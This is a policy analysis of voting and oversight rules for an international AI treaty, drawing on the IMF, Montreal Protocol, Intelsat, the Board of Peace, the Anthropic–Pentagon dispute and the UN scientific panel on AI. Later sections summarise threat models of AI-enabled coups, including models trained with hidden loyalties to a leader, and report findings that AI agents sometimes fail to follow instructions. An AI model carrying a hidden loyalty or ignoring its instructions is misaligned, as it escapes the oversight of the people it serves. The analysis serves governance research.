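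The veto also gave power to the US Congress. In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a reform that doubled the quotas and moved voting shares towards emerging economies such as China. Members with 85% of the votes had to accept it, and Congress did not approve it until December 2015. The reform took effect the next month, five years after the governors approved it. A compute threshold that took as long to change would be badly out of date.

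### Adjusting limits under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a faster procedure for tightening limits on chemicals it already covers. Its parties can do this by a decision called an adjustment, which needs no new ratification. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, an adjustment can pass with two-thirds of the parties present and voting, as long as these include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. It then binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally after six months. Adding a new chemical to the treaty still takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

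The 1987 version of the rule required two-thirds of the parties, representing at least half of the world's consumption of the chemicals, so the largest consumers had the most say. In 1990 the parties replaced the consumption test with the two majorities, in the same package that created a fund to help developing countries comply. The change protected developing countries regardless of how much they already consumed. In practice, the parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus. The voting rule may still have helped them agree, because a lone objector knows that the others can go ahead without it.

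For an AI treaty, the two groups could be states that host frontier laboratories and states that do not. Suppose the treaty has 40 parties, five of them hosts, and all 40 vote. Lowering the compute threshold would take 27 votes, including at least three of the hosts and at least 18 of the 35 other states. No single state could block the change, and the states without laboratories could not impose it on the hosts.

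The weak point of a double majority is the size of the smaller group. If only the United States and China counted as hosts, a majority of hosts would require both, so each would have a veto even if the treaty didn't provide for one. A wider definition could include countries with large data centres or with factories that make chips and chip-making equipment, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. But the United States and China would see the purpose of the wider definition, and would negotiate over who counts as a host instead of over vetoes. Whichever definition they choose, drafters should count the members of each group before agreeing to a double majority, and include a rule for what happens if a group shrinks to two or three.

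### Intelsat's shares and cap

Intelsat was an intergovernmental organisation that built and ran a worldwide network of communications satellites. Under its interim agreement of 1964, votes followed investment, and the American company Comsat started with 61%. Important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, which initially meant 73.5% of the vote. The other members held 39% between them, so they could not pass an important decision without the United States, which in turn needed support from some of them.

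A permanent agreement replaced this arrangement in 1973. It tied shares to each member's use of the satellites and capped any one governor's votes on the board at 40%, with any excess divided equally among the other governors. A substantive proposal needed the approval of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, however few votes they held. A governor with 40% of the votes could alone prevent a two-thirds majority, but needed three other governors to stop a proposal from passing the second way.

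Unlike a double majority, which removes ways to win, an alternative route adds them. In the five-member council, if a proposal needs 85 votes, five coalitions win, and A and B have vetoes. If any four members can also pass it, ACDE and BCDE win too, and both vetoes disappear. A, B and C then have about 24% of the power each, and D and E about 14% each. The council remains slow, since only seven of 32 coalitions win.

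In 2025 the research organisation Forethought proposed Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Forethought mainly argued that Intelsat shows several countries can jointly build a commercially and strategically important technology in a way that benefits both the leading country and its allies. Intelsat also shows that a leading country may accept a smaller share of control over time, since the United States gave up its built-in majority within a decade.

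The United States may have less reason to share control of AI than it had to share control of satellites. An international call needs equipment at both ends, so Comsat could not run a global network without foreign partners. An American laboratory can train a model at home, although it relies on foreign companies for chips. Intelsat also paid its members a return on their investment. A treaty that stops training runs has no revenue to divide, so it can't reward a leading state in the same way for giving up votes.

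### What happened when the Baruch Plan tried to remove the veto

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity. He insisted that no state should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the agreement.

The Soviet Union refused. On 30 December the commission approved its report on the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote helps explain the refusal, because all the other members had sided with the United States and the Soviet Union could expect much the same result in any later vote on whether it had cheated. It still had its veto in the Security Council, so the plan could go no further without its consent.

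The veto was only part of the dispute. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while other countries gave up the chance to build their own. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They attribute the plan's failure to Cold War tension, concerns about sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics, among other causes. In one of these works, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will not consider an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. If they are right, a better voting rule alone would not have saved the plan.

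A treaty can bar the accused state from voting and also require support from outside the accuser's alliance. For instance, a finding against China could need votes from several states that have no defence treaty with the United States, and a finding against the United States could need votes from several of its allies or from states outside both camps. This would make false accusations harder to uphold, but it would also take longer to prove true ones. It would also give power to uncommitted states, which both sides would then try to win over with chips and loans.

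Hatz also reports Boudreaux and colleagues' comparison with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they argue became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. If they are right, states may accept majority votes on AI only when they fear each other's AI labs more than being outvoted.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

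China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) records that 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China became the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organisation was still preparing to start full operations.

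WAICO, the AI cooperation organisation unveiled by China, has a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat in Shanghai that carries them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written for a European project that follows standards policy in China, lists members including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Serbia. The United States, Japan, India and all EU countries are absent. The organisation's priorities are training, technology sharing and matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and it is not designed to limit training runs.

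Neither the ministry's account nor SESEC's gives the Council's voting rule or the scale of contributions, and China's power in the Council depends heavily on both. With one vote each and a simple majority, China would need the support of 19 of the other 37 members to pass anything, and the other members could outvote it. Under consensus, China could block every decision, but so could any other member, including Lesotho. If votes were weighted by contributions, China might get a veto or even a majority, since as host and founder it is likely to be among the largest contributors.

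China would have a good deal of influence even if all members had equal votes. SESEC points out that most members have limited technical capacity, and leaves open whether the organisation will produce genuine pluralism or spread Chinese-led standards. A member that relies on Chinese models, training and equipment may vote with China without being told to. The alliance between A and E created the same weakness in the five-member example. A government considering membership should therefore ask for the contribution scale and the staffing rules as well as the voting rule.

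### A UN majority without the United States or the EU

In late November 2026, the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, its economic committee, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft covers the UN's role in discussing civilian uses of AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), drawing on the UN's press release, described objections from the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, named Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The full Assembly was due to consider the resolution in December, but adopting it would not bind states.

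The result depends heavily on the counting rule. UN committees ignore abstentions when they work out a majority, so the draft won 58% of the votes that counted, with support from only 41% of the UN's members. Under a two-thirds rule, it would have needed 91 of the 136 votes for or against and fallen 12 short. If a treaty let a simple majority of those voting set its training limits, a minority of its parties could therefore bind all of them.

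Not all of the 57 opponents rejected a role for the UN. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and Ireland, for the EU, complained that the text tried to influence a separate UN process before real discussion had begun. Mexico voted in favour but wanted existing mandates respected. Zambia abstained because no money had been secured for poor countries to take part in the next AI dialogue, and an equal vote is worth little to a government that can't afford to participate.

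A majority vote works best when the states that win it can also carry out the decision. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations. The majority could carry out that decision without American help because it needed only a list of willing scientists, but it could not have closed an American data centre without that help.

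In 2025 the United States and Russia both voted against a UN resolution on military AI, though the United States had supported a similar one the year before. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's fear of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". A treaty that let other members outvote either country would face this objection before any vote took place.

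### Matching the rule to the decision

One treaty can use several voting rules. A simple majority with one vote per member is enough for meetings, routine reports and other matters that members can easily reverse, since mistakes do little harm and deadlock would be a nuisance. Permanent changes to the compute threshold are better suited to the Montreal Protocol's model, which requires two-thirds of the parties and a majority in each of two groups, as long as neither group is so small that one member can block a change.

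Under reverse voting, a decision takes effect unless enough members reject it. For example, if the technical staff announced a temporary cut in the threshold, the cut could stand for its fixed period unless two-thirds of the council voted to cancel it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses a strong form of this rule, in which members must adopt a ruling in a trade dispute unless they all agree not to. The losing side can't block the ruling because the winning side would also have to agree to reject it.

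Reverse voting moves the advantage from those who want delay to whoever makes the proposal, so it is safe only if the proposer is independent and the decision expires. It can also push a determined state to look for a veto elsewhere. The United States could not block individual WTO rulings, but it could block appointments to the WTO's appeal body, which needed consensus. It refused to agree to new judges, and from December 2019 the body could not hear appeals. If an AI treaty used majority voting to find violations but consensus to appoint investigators, one state could obstruct investigations in the same way.

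## Limiting what one national leader can do

A fair voting rule achieves little if one person can overrule the result. The Charter of the Board of Peace, which Donald Trump launched at Davos on 22 January 2026, gives every member state one vote. It also names Trump as chairman and requires the chairman's approval for every decision the members make. The board deals with peace-building, not AI, but it shows how a treaty can put one person above its member states.

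### The Board of Peace

The White House did not release the charter when it announced the signing, according to Just Security's *Establishing the Board of Peace* (2026). Magid's *Full text* (2026) reproduces the version sent with the invitations, so the signed text may differ in places.

| Matter | What the chairman can do | What the members can do |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | Choose which states may join | Nothing |
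| Renewal | Renew a member's term or let it lapse after three years at most | Escape the limit by paying over $1 billion in the first year |
| Removal | Remove any member | Veto the removal by two-thirds |
| Decisions | Approve or reject every decision, and break ties | Pass proposals by a majority of those voting |
| Interpretation | Act as "the final authority" on what the charter means | Nothing |
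| Succession | Name the next chairman | Nothing |
| Dissolution | Dissolve the board at any time, or let it lapse at the end of any odd-numbered year | Nothing |
| Amendment | Confirm or reject every amendment | Approve amendments by two-thirds, or unanimously for the main chapters |

Some of these powers strengthen each other. Suppose the board has 30 members and the chairman wants to remove one. If 20 members object, they have exactly the two-thirds they need to stop him. But if he first invites six friendly states to join, the board has 36 members and the objectors need 24 votes, so they lose. Trump has already used his control over invitations, withdrawing Canada's after a speech by its prime minister.

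The charter also creates an Executive Board to carry out the organisation's work. The chairman appoints and can remove all its members. The board can replace a chairman who has become incapable, but only by a unanimous vote, so one loyal member is enough to keep him in place. If the member states argued that he had exceeded his powers, he would also decide that dispute.

Trump chairs the Board of Peace personally, not as president of the United States, so he could remain chair after leaving office. JURIST's *Trump's Board of Peace* (2026) points out that the next American president would then represent the United States on a board Trump still chaired.

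The case for this arrangement is that one chairman can decide in a day what a council might debate for months, and everyone knows whom to blame for the result. The preamble calls for "a more nimble and effective international peace-building body" and criticises institutions that have too often failed. Even JURIST, which compares the board to a sole proprietorship, accepts that it could succeed in rebuilding Gaza.

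Speed matters for AI as well, but a leader could order short pauses without having the power to choose the members, interpret the treaty or name a successor. Making one leader clearly responsible tells the members whom to blame, but this is of limited use if they cannot dismiss that leader.

The first legal objection concerns the board's scope. Moitra (2026), in *The Charter of the Board of Peace*, notes that the UN Security Council authorised a transitional body for Gaza, but the charter gives the board a much broader remit. The charter does not mention Gaza, and the UN mandate expires at the end of 2027. At the signing, Trump said "we can do pretty much whatever we want to do", but added that the board would work with the UN (bne IntelliNews, *Trump launches Board of Peace in Davos*, 2026). JURIST also doubts that a later chairman who was a private citizen could lawfully exercise authority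 under an American executive agreement, which the president makes without the Senate's consent.

The members do have some protection, since the board cannot act on their territory without their consent or demand money from them, and any member can leave at once. An AI treaty could not copy those limits, because it has to bind states that object to a particular inspection or pause. Under the MIRI draft, a state that left would also have to give up its large chip clusters. The chairman's powers would therefore be far more dangerous in such a treaty.

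### Offices without names

One remedy is to name no individual in the treaty and have the parties elect the chair for a fixed term. JURIST suggests that the members choose Trump's successor as chair collectively, or that the post go to whoever is US president. The second option would end one man's control but give the same powers to each US president in turn.

A rotating chair prevents one country's leader from keeping the post indefinitely, but it can give the post to the wrong country at a bad time. The presidency of the UN Security Council changes every month, and Russia held it in February 2022 when it invaded Ukraine. This mattered less than it might have, because the presidency carries little power. Russia blocked the resolution condemning the invasion with the veto it holds as a permanent member.

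Rotating the chair of an AI treaty's council among countries is safe only if the chair has few powers. The chair could call and run meetings, while any party could add an item to the agenda and a deputy could take over when the council discussed the chair's own country. Frequent rotation would leave inexperienced chairs dependent on the secretariat, so the treaty also has to limit the secretariat's powers.

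### Leaving by executive decision

A leader who cannot control a treaty may still be able to withdraw their country from it. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to consent to a treaty but does not specify who can end one, and presidents have often withdrawn from treaties on their own. In 2019 Congress required the president to warn it 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting the 120 days, and its lawyers argued that the requirement was unconstitutional. The United States left the treaty that November.

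US presidents can also join some international organisations without congressional approval. Just Security's *Expert Q&A on the Charter of the Board of Peace* (2026) explains that this may be lawful when membership brings few obligations, though Congress would still have to provide any money. The United States joined the International Solar Alliance this way in 2021, and the Trump administration announced in January 2026 that it would leave. An AI agreement that depended on one president's signature might likewise end after the next election.

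A notice period can delay withdrawal, but how much this helps depends on when elections fall. The Paris Agreement barred withdrawal for its first three years and then required a year's notice. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not leave until 4 November 2020, the day after a presidential election. Joe Biden won that election, and the United States rejoined within a month of his taking office. When Trump gave notice again in January 2025, only the one-year period applied, and the United States had left by January 2026, with three years of his term remaining.

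A notice period long enough to reach the next election would have to last about four years, and few governments would accept that. A one-year period would still give other parties time to respond, provided inspections and training limits stayed in force until it ended. But it would only postpone the danger, because a government could use the year to assemble more chips and then train quickly once the limits lapsed. A training run that takes 10,000 chips about 139 days would take 100,000 of the same chips about two weeks.

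Requiring a vote in parliament before withdrawal is a stronger check where the courts will enforce it. South Africa's government gave notice in 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court. The following year, a South African court ruled that the government needed parliament's approval first, and the government revoked the notice. A treaty could apply this rule to all its members by requiring proof of a legislative vote for a withdrawal notice to be valid.

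The rule would restrain some leaders much more than others. A president whose party controls the legislature may win the vote easily, and in China the National People's Congress would almost certainly approve whatever the leadership proposed. Governments with strong parliaments might reasonably object that the rule makes leaving harder for them than for their rivals.

### Dismissing the national regulators

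A leader can also stay in the treaty and control how the state carries it out. Most designs leave much of the enforcement to national regulators, so it matters who can dismiss them.

President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, although a statute allowed him to remove commissioners only for causes such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this restriction was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had permitted such restrictions.

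The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) summarizes the Supreme Court's reasoning. The court held that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so officials who use that power must answer to the president and the president must be free to remove them. It counted issuing binding rules, judging cases within an agency and suing in federal court as uses of executive power. The three dissenting justices replied that the Constitution has no specific provision on removal and that the ruling unsettled more than a century of practice.

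The decision formally covers only the FTC. But an American AI regulator that set rules for laboratories and punished violations would do much the same work, so a law protecting its members from dismissal would probably fail too. On the same day, the court sided with a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, but it relied on the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack. Bomboy (2026) describes that ruling as narrow in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

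Congress could still require Senate approval for appointments, a minimum number of members at each meeting, or a supermajority for decisions. Suppose an AI commission has five members, at most three from the president's party, and needs four votes to act. Members of the president's party could not issue a permit alone, and if the president dismissed the other two members, the commission could not act.

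If a president disables the regulator by dismissing two of its members, the effect depends on whether laboratories need a permit to start a new run, as it does when a treaty council is deadlocked. If permits are required, nobody can start a new run until the president fills the seats; otherwise, every laboratory in the country can go ahead without the regulator. A permit requirement therefore gives a president who favours the laboratories a reason to keep the regulator working. It also lets a president who dislikes a particular laboratory delay it, which is one reason to let a treaty body review refusals.

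### Pressure on a laboratory

Laboratories can sometimes resist a government, but a 2026 dispute shows how much doing so can hurt them. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted a contract that let it use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

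According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 24 February gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the models without restrictions or label it a supply chain risk, a category Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it, including work that had nothing to do with the military.

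The government's argument was partly about democracy. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations, which he and Trump thought elected leaders should control. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) similarly argued that a supplier of critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses. Anthropic replied that it did not make military decisions, that the technology was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that it would help the department change suppliers.

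The courts reached different conclusions. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and exceeded its authority under the statute. She accepted that the department could buy AI elsewhere, but found no sound basis for the wider penalties. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could interfere with models the military was already using.

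Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, which the company challenged in Washington. On 25 September the appeals court there upheld that designation by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design future models to refuse authorised tasks, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it.

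On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to do so. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

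Suppose a treaty banned a training run and a president told a laboratory to carry it out anyway. If national law made the ban binding, the laboratory would have a better legal argument than Anthropic had, because the limit would come from the state's own commitment rather than a company's terms of use. The laboratory could still lose government business while the case was in court, and winning under one law might not protect it under another. The treaty should therefore forbid retaliation against anyone who refuses to break it, and let them report the order directly to a treaty body. This would not prevent the pressure, but other parties to the treaty would hear of it sooner.

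### When regulators answer to a ruling party

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, enforced by politically independent national regulators. These regulators could stop training runs, revoke licences and break up companies. This design would be hard to make work in China, where regulators work under the Communist Party and enforcement tends to come in campaigns that follow the party's priorities. A regulator might apply the treaty properly at first, then be pressed to overlook one under-reported training run or accept one weakened test, and eventually protect a laboratory that was far over the limit.

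Local governments can cause the same problem without instruction from Beijing. Provincial officials gain from growth and prestige, and a leading laboratory brings both. During the air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. This changed only when the central government sent inspection teams that bypassed local officials. Such teams could find a data centre that a province was hiding, but they would not help if the national leadership wanted it hidden.

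China's civil nuclear industry suggests a more realistic approach. Its regulators also sit within Party-led ministries, but they work alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Competent staff and outside verification partly make up for their lack of independence. The precedent has a large gap, because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which civilian sites to offer for inspection and keeps its weapons programme outside the system.

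After *Slaughter*, treaty drafters cannot safely assume that regulators in the United States will be independent either. A treaty would do better to specify what each state must let outsiders verify, such as its chips and the hours they run, than how its regulators should relate to its leader. An important difference between the two systems remains, which is that an American laboratory can sue its government and sometimes win.

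### Ruling with fewer people

Leaders have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers, police officers and officials can refuse an order, delay it or tell a journalist about it, and a leader who expects many of them to do so may not give the order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could weaken this check by doing these people's work.

A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey the leader's orders, even illegal ones. Someone with access to the training process could give a model a hidden loyalty that would remain after other institutions adopted the model. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack or develop weapons faster than anyone else could respond.

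The argument depends on AI becoming able to do jobs for which a leader now needs people. Even then, somebody would have to guard the data centres and keep the electricity on, and rivals might have capable systems of their own. But a leader would need to replace only enough of the people likely to refuse. Mass surveillance and armed force, the two subjects of Anthropic's restrictions, have traditionally required many people to cooperate.

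An exemption for government projects is a serious weakness in an AI treaty. Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10^25 calculations but exempted national defence, as the Council of Europe's AI convention does. A president could sign a defence contract with a laboratory, and the laboratory could then carry out a run ten times the limit in the same building, with the same chips and staff, while inspectors had to stay outside. The president would control the country's most capable model, in the place where outsiders could see the least.

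The remedy is to apply the same training limit to everyone, including armed forces and intelligence agencies. Militaries would find it hard to accept even inspectors who only counted chips and running hours, because the size and location of a secret data centre are useful to an enemy. Some states might therefore refuse to join. A treaty could make the limit easier to accept by letting states use permitted models for defence, without letting them train larger models in secret.

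Davidson and colleagues also recommend testing models for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to powerful systems. A parliament or court with its own capable AI could more easily notice what the executive was doing, but wider access would also make the models easier to steal or misuse.

### AI that refuses to break the treaty

If AI replaces officials who might have refused an illegal order, the AI could refuse instead. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that follow instructions unless doing so would violate a designated treaty. Other states would want proof that the agents worked this way, but they might not need to monitor every order a government gave its agents.

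It is difficult to decide who should interpret the treaty for the agents. Suppose it forbids AI attacks on critical infrastructure, and a general orders an agent to shut down a power station that supplies both a military base and a town. The agent has to decide whether the ban applies. If it must accept its own government's interpretation, the leader can choose one that permits the shutdown, much as the chairman of the Board of Peace can choose how to interpret its charter.

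*Treaty-Following AI* considers two alternatives. The agents could apply the interpretation rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which start from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. But agents from different laboratories might read the same clause differently, and whoever trained them would influence how they read it. The treaty could instead set its own rules of interpretation and create a body to settle disputes. That body would be more independent of the leader but probably too slow for a general who needed an answer in minutes.

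The Washington appeals court took seriously the fear that an overly constrained model could shut down during a military operation, and a treaty-following agent would raise the same fear. The international body could reduce it by ruling on likely cases in advance, so that commanders knew what their agents would refuse to do. In unforeseen cases, the agents could refuse to take irreversible actions until they had a ruling. A military might accept that delay for a cyberattack it had months to plan, but is unlikely to accept it for defence against incoming missiles.

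A government could also retrain its agents to ignore the treaty, or keep a second set hidden from other states. Inspectors would have to check which agents a government was really using, including those on military computers, so the proposal does not avoid the argument over exempt state projects.

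## Giving scientists authority over the facts

A leader who cannot overrule a treaty's votes can still dispute the facts behind them. If a government insists that a model trained on its territory is harmless, and nobody the other parties trust has examined it, those parties have little more than suspicion to vote on. A scientific body can give all the parties the same facts to start from. How much power it takes from governments depends on what the treaty requires them to do in response to its findings.

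### Advising, forcing a decision and certifying

The weakest mandate is to advise. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation has had this role since 1955. It assesses the sources and risks of radiation, and bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency use its findings when they write safety standards. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) argues that separating the assessment from the standard-setting has kept the committee credible through periods of political tension. Advice helps small states most, because they could not afford to do the research themselves. Powerful states give up very little, since they can ignore a report without explaining why.

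A stronger mandate would require states to act on a finding by a deadline or publish their reasons for refusing. Under Britain's climate law, for example, the government must publish its reasons if it sets an emissions limit that differs from the one its Climate Change Committee recommended. Under an AI treaty, if a panel found that models below the compute threshold could now help someone build a biological weapon, the council might have 60 days to lower the threshold or explain why not. The council would still decide, but members that benefit from delay could no longer leave the item off the agenda. A government willing to publish bad reasons would lose little, but reverse voting on the panel's findings would put more pressure on it.

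The strongest mandate is to certify, which means that an activity stays forbidden until the scientists confirm that it meets a condition. CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, lets a country export many protected species only if a scientific authority has advised that the trade will not threaten the species' survival. But each country designates its own authority, so the exporting country chooses who judges its exports.

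Certification gives scientists a veto, which gives others more reason to try to influence their appointments. A laboratory with a billion-dollar training run waiting for a certificate has far more reason to hire, flatter or discredit a panel member than one that expects a critical report. A certifying panel would also lose some of the protection that Velasco and colleagues see in keeping assessment separate from regulation. The rules on who sits on the panel and who controls its text therefore matter more as its mandate gets stronger.

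### Government approval at the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, gives governments more control over its wording than any other major scientific body does. Scientists write its long reports and draft a short summary for policymakers, which is the only part most people read. Delegates from the IPCC's 195 member governments then go through the summary line by line and approve it by consensus (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016, *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*).

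Governments accept the full chapters as a comprehensive and balanced account without debating each line. According to the IPCC (2024), the authors can then revise the chapters to keep them consistent with the approved summary, so an edit that delegates demand in the summary can also affect the chapters. If governments cannot reach consensus on a report, the IPCC's principles, reproduced by the US environmental regulator EPA (2016), call for them to explain their differing views, which are recorded on request.

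In practice, delegates have sometimes removed the disputed material instead. Aberystwyth University's *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC* (2024), by a researcher who had studied the organisation for 15 years, mentions the deletion of whole sections. Carbon Brief's *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* reports that in 2014 delegates could not agree on how to present differences between countries' emissions and, with time running out, dropped the material. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, citing the only media outlet allowed in the room, reports that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that weakened a summary in 2023.

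Governments can also delay a report. By spring 2026 they had failed at five meetings in a row to agree when the next main reports should come out (Carbon Brief's *Q&A*). Some countries want the reports in 2028, in time for a UN review of climate action. China, India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have argued for a later date, saying developing countries need time to review the drafts (Carbon Brief's *IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock*). A former IPCC author told Carbon Brief that the opposition was a "clear tactic" to play down the science. Each explanation may be true of some countries. Long negotiations also hurt small and poor countries. One meeting in 2025 ran more than 30 hours over, and many delegations from small islands and the poorest countries had to leave before the final decisions (Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after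 most difficult meeting in China*).

The main argument for government approval is that it commits governments to the findings they approve. *Governmental Approval*, a chapter on the practice, explains that governments that have approved a statement are generally expected not to question it in other negotiations, particularly those under the UN climate treaty. Saudi Arabia, for example, would find it harder to dismiss a finding it had accepted word by word, even if the wording was weaker than the scientists wanted.

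This argument has some support, since the IPCC's assessments formed the scientific basis of the Paris Agreement. But adopting a report can commit a government to very little. In October 2018 governments adopted the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, although the United States refused to endorse its findings (Bose and Raman, 2018, *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting*). Two months later, at UN climate talks in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait blocked a text that would have welcomed the report.

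For AI, line-by-line approval by governments would probably do more harm than good. An IPCC cycle takes six or seven years, and a report on frontier models would be out of date long before delegates finished with it. Each finding would also need the consent of the states with the most to lose from it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which experts draft the annual report and a separate advisory council can review it and add footnotes. A government that disagrees with a finding could then put its objection on the same page, but could not delete the finding.

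### The UN panel

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI decide the text of its reports. Governments exercised their influence earlier, by setting the rules for selecting members. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General publishes an open call, gives due consideration to governments' nominations and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. At most two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may be a UN employee. The membership must also balance regions and genders. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

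The Inquirer reported that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. It also quoted an American complaint about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. Germany, China and the United States have two members each, and 34 other countries have one each.

In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing the expert's close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not vote against one member without voting against the other 39. Separate votes would have allowed that,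 but they would also have let a majority reject any scientist it disliked. It would be safer to let any state challenge a nominee for a conflict of interest and have an independent committee decide.

The limit of two members per employer restrains each company but not the industry, so ten companies could together supply half of the panel. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Oweke also writes that when the founding states argued over the panel's independence, developing countries wanted governments to have some administrative link to it, and richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. They agreed more easily on keeping technology companies at a distance. A treaty could act on that agreement by also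 capping the total number of members whom laboratories employ or fund.

Members must disclose all conflicts of interest, as candidates and while they serve, but the Assembly did not require anyone to publish the disclosures. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, point out that the panel's first report contains no declarations by individual members. It names the donors, which are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but not the amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence of capture. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reports that in September the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after Byline Times investigated links between the panel and funders of OpenAI and Anthropic.

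The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable public database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. Publication is better for a panel that can stop a training run, and members should also have to step aside when a decision affects someone who pays them. Publication may put off some good scientists who value their privacy.

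### What the UN panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence of cases in which they already do not. It also found that companies largely design the methods used to evaluate them. AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological and chemical weapons, but the panel considered the extent of the risk poorly understood.

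Military AI is outside the panel's mandate, so a treaty that applied the same training limit to armed forces would need a scientific body with a wider mandate.

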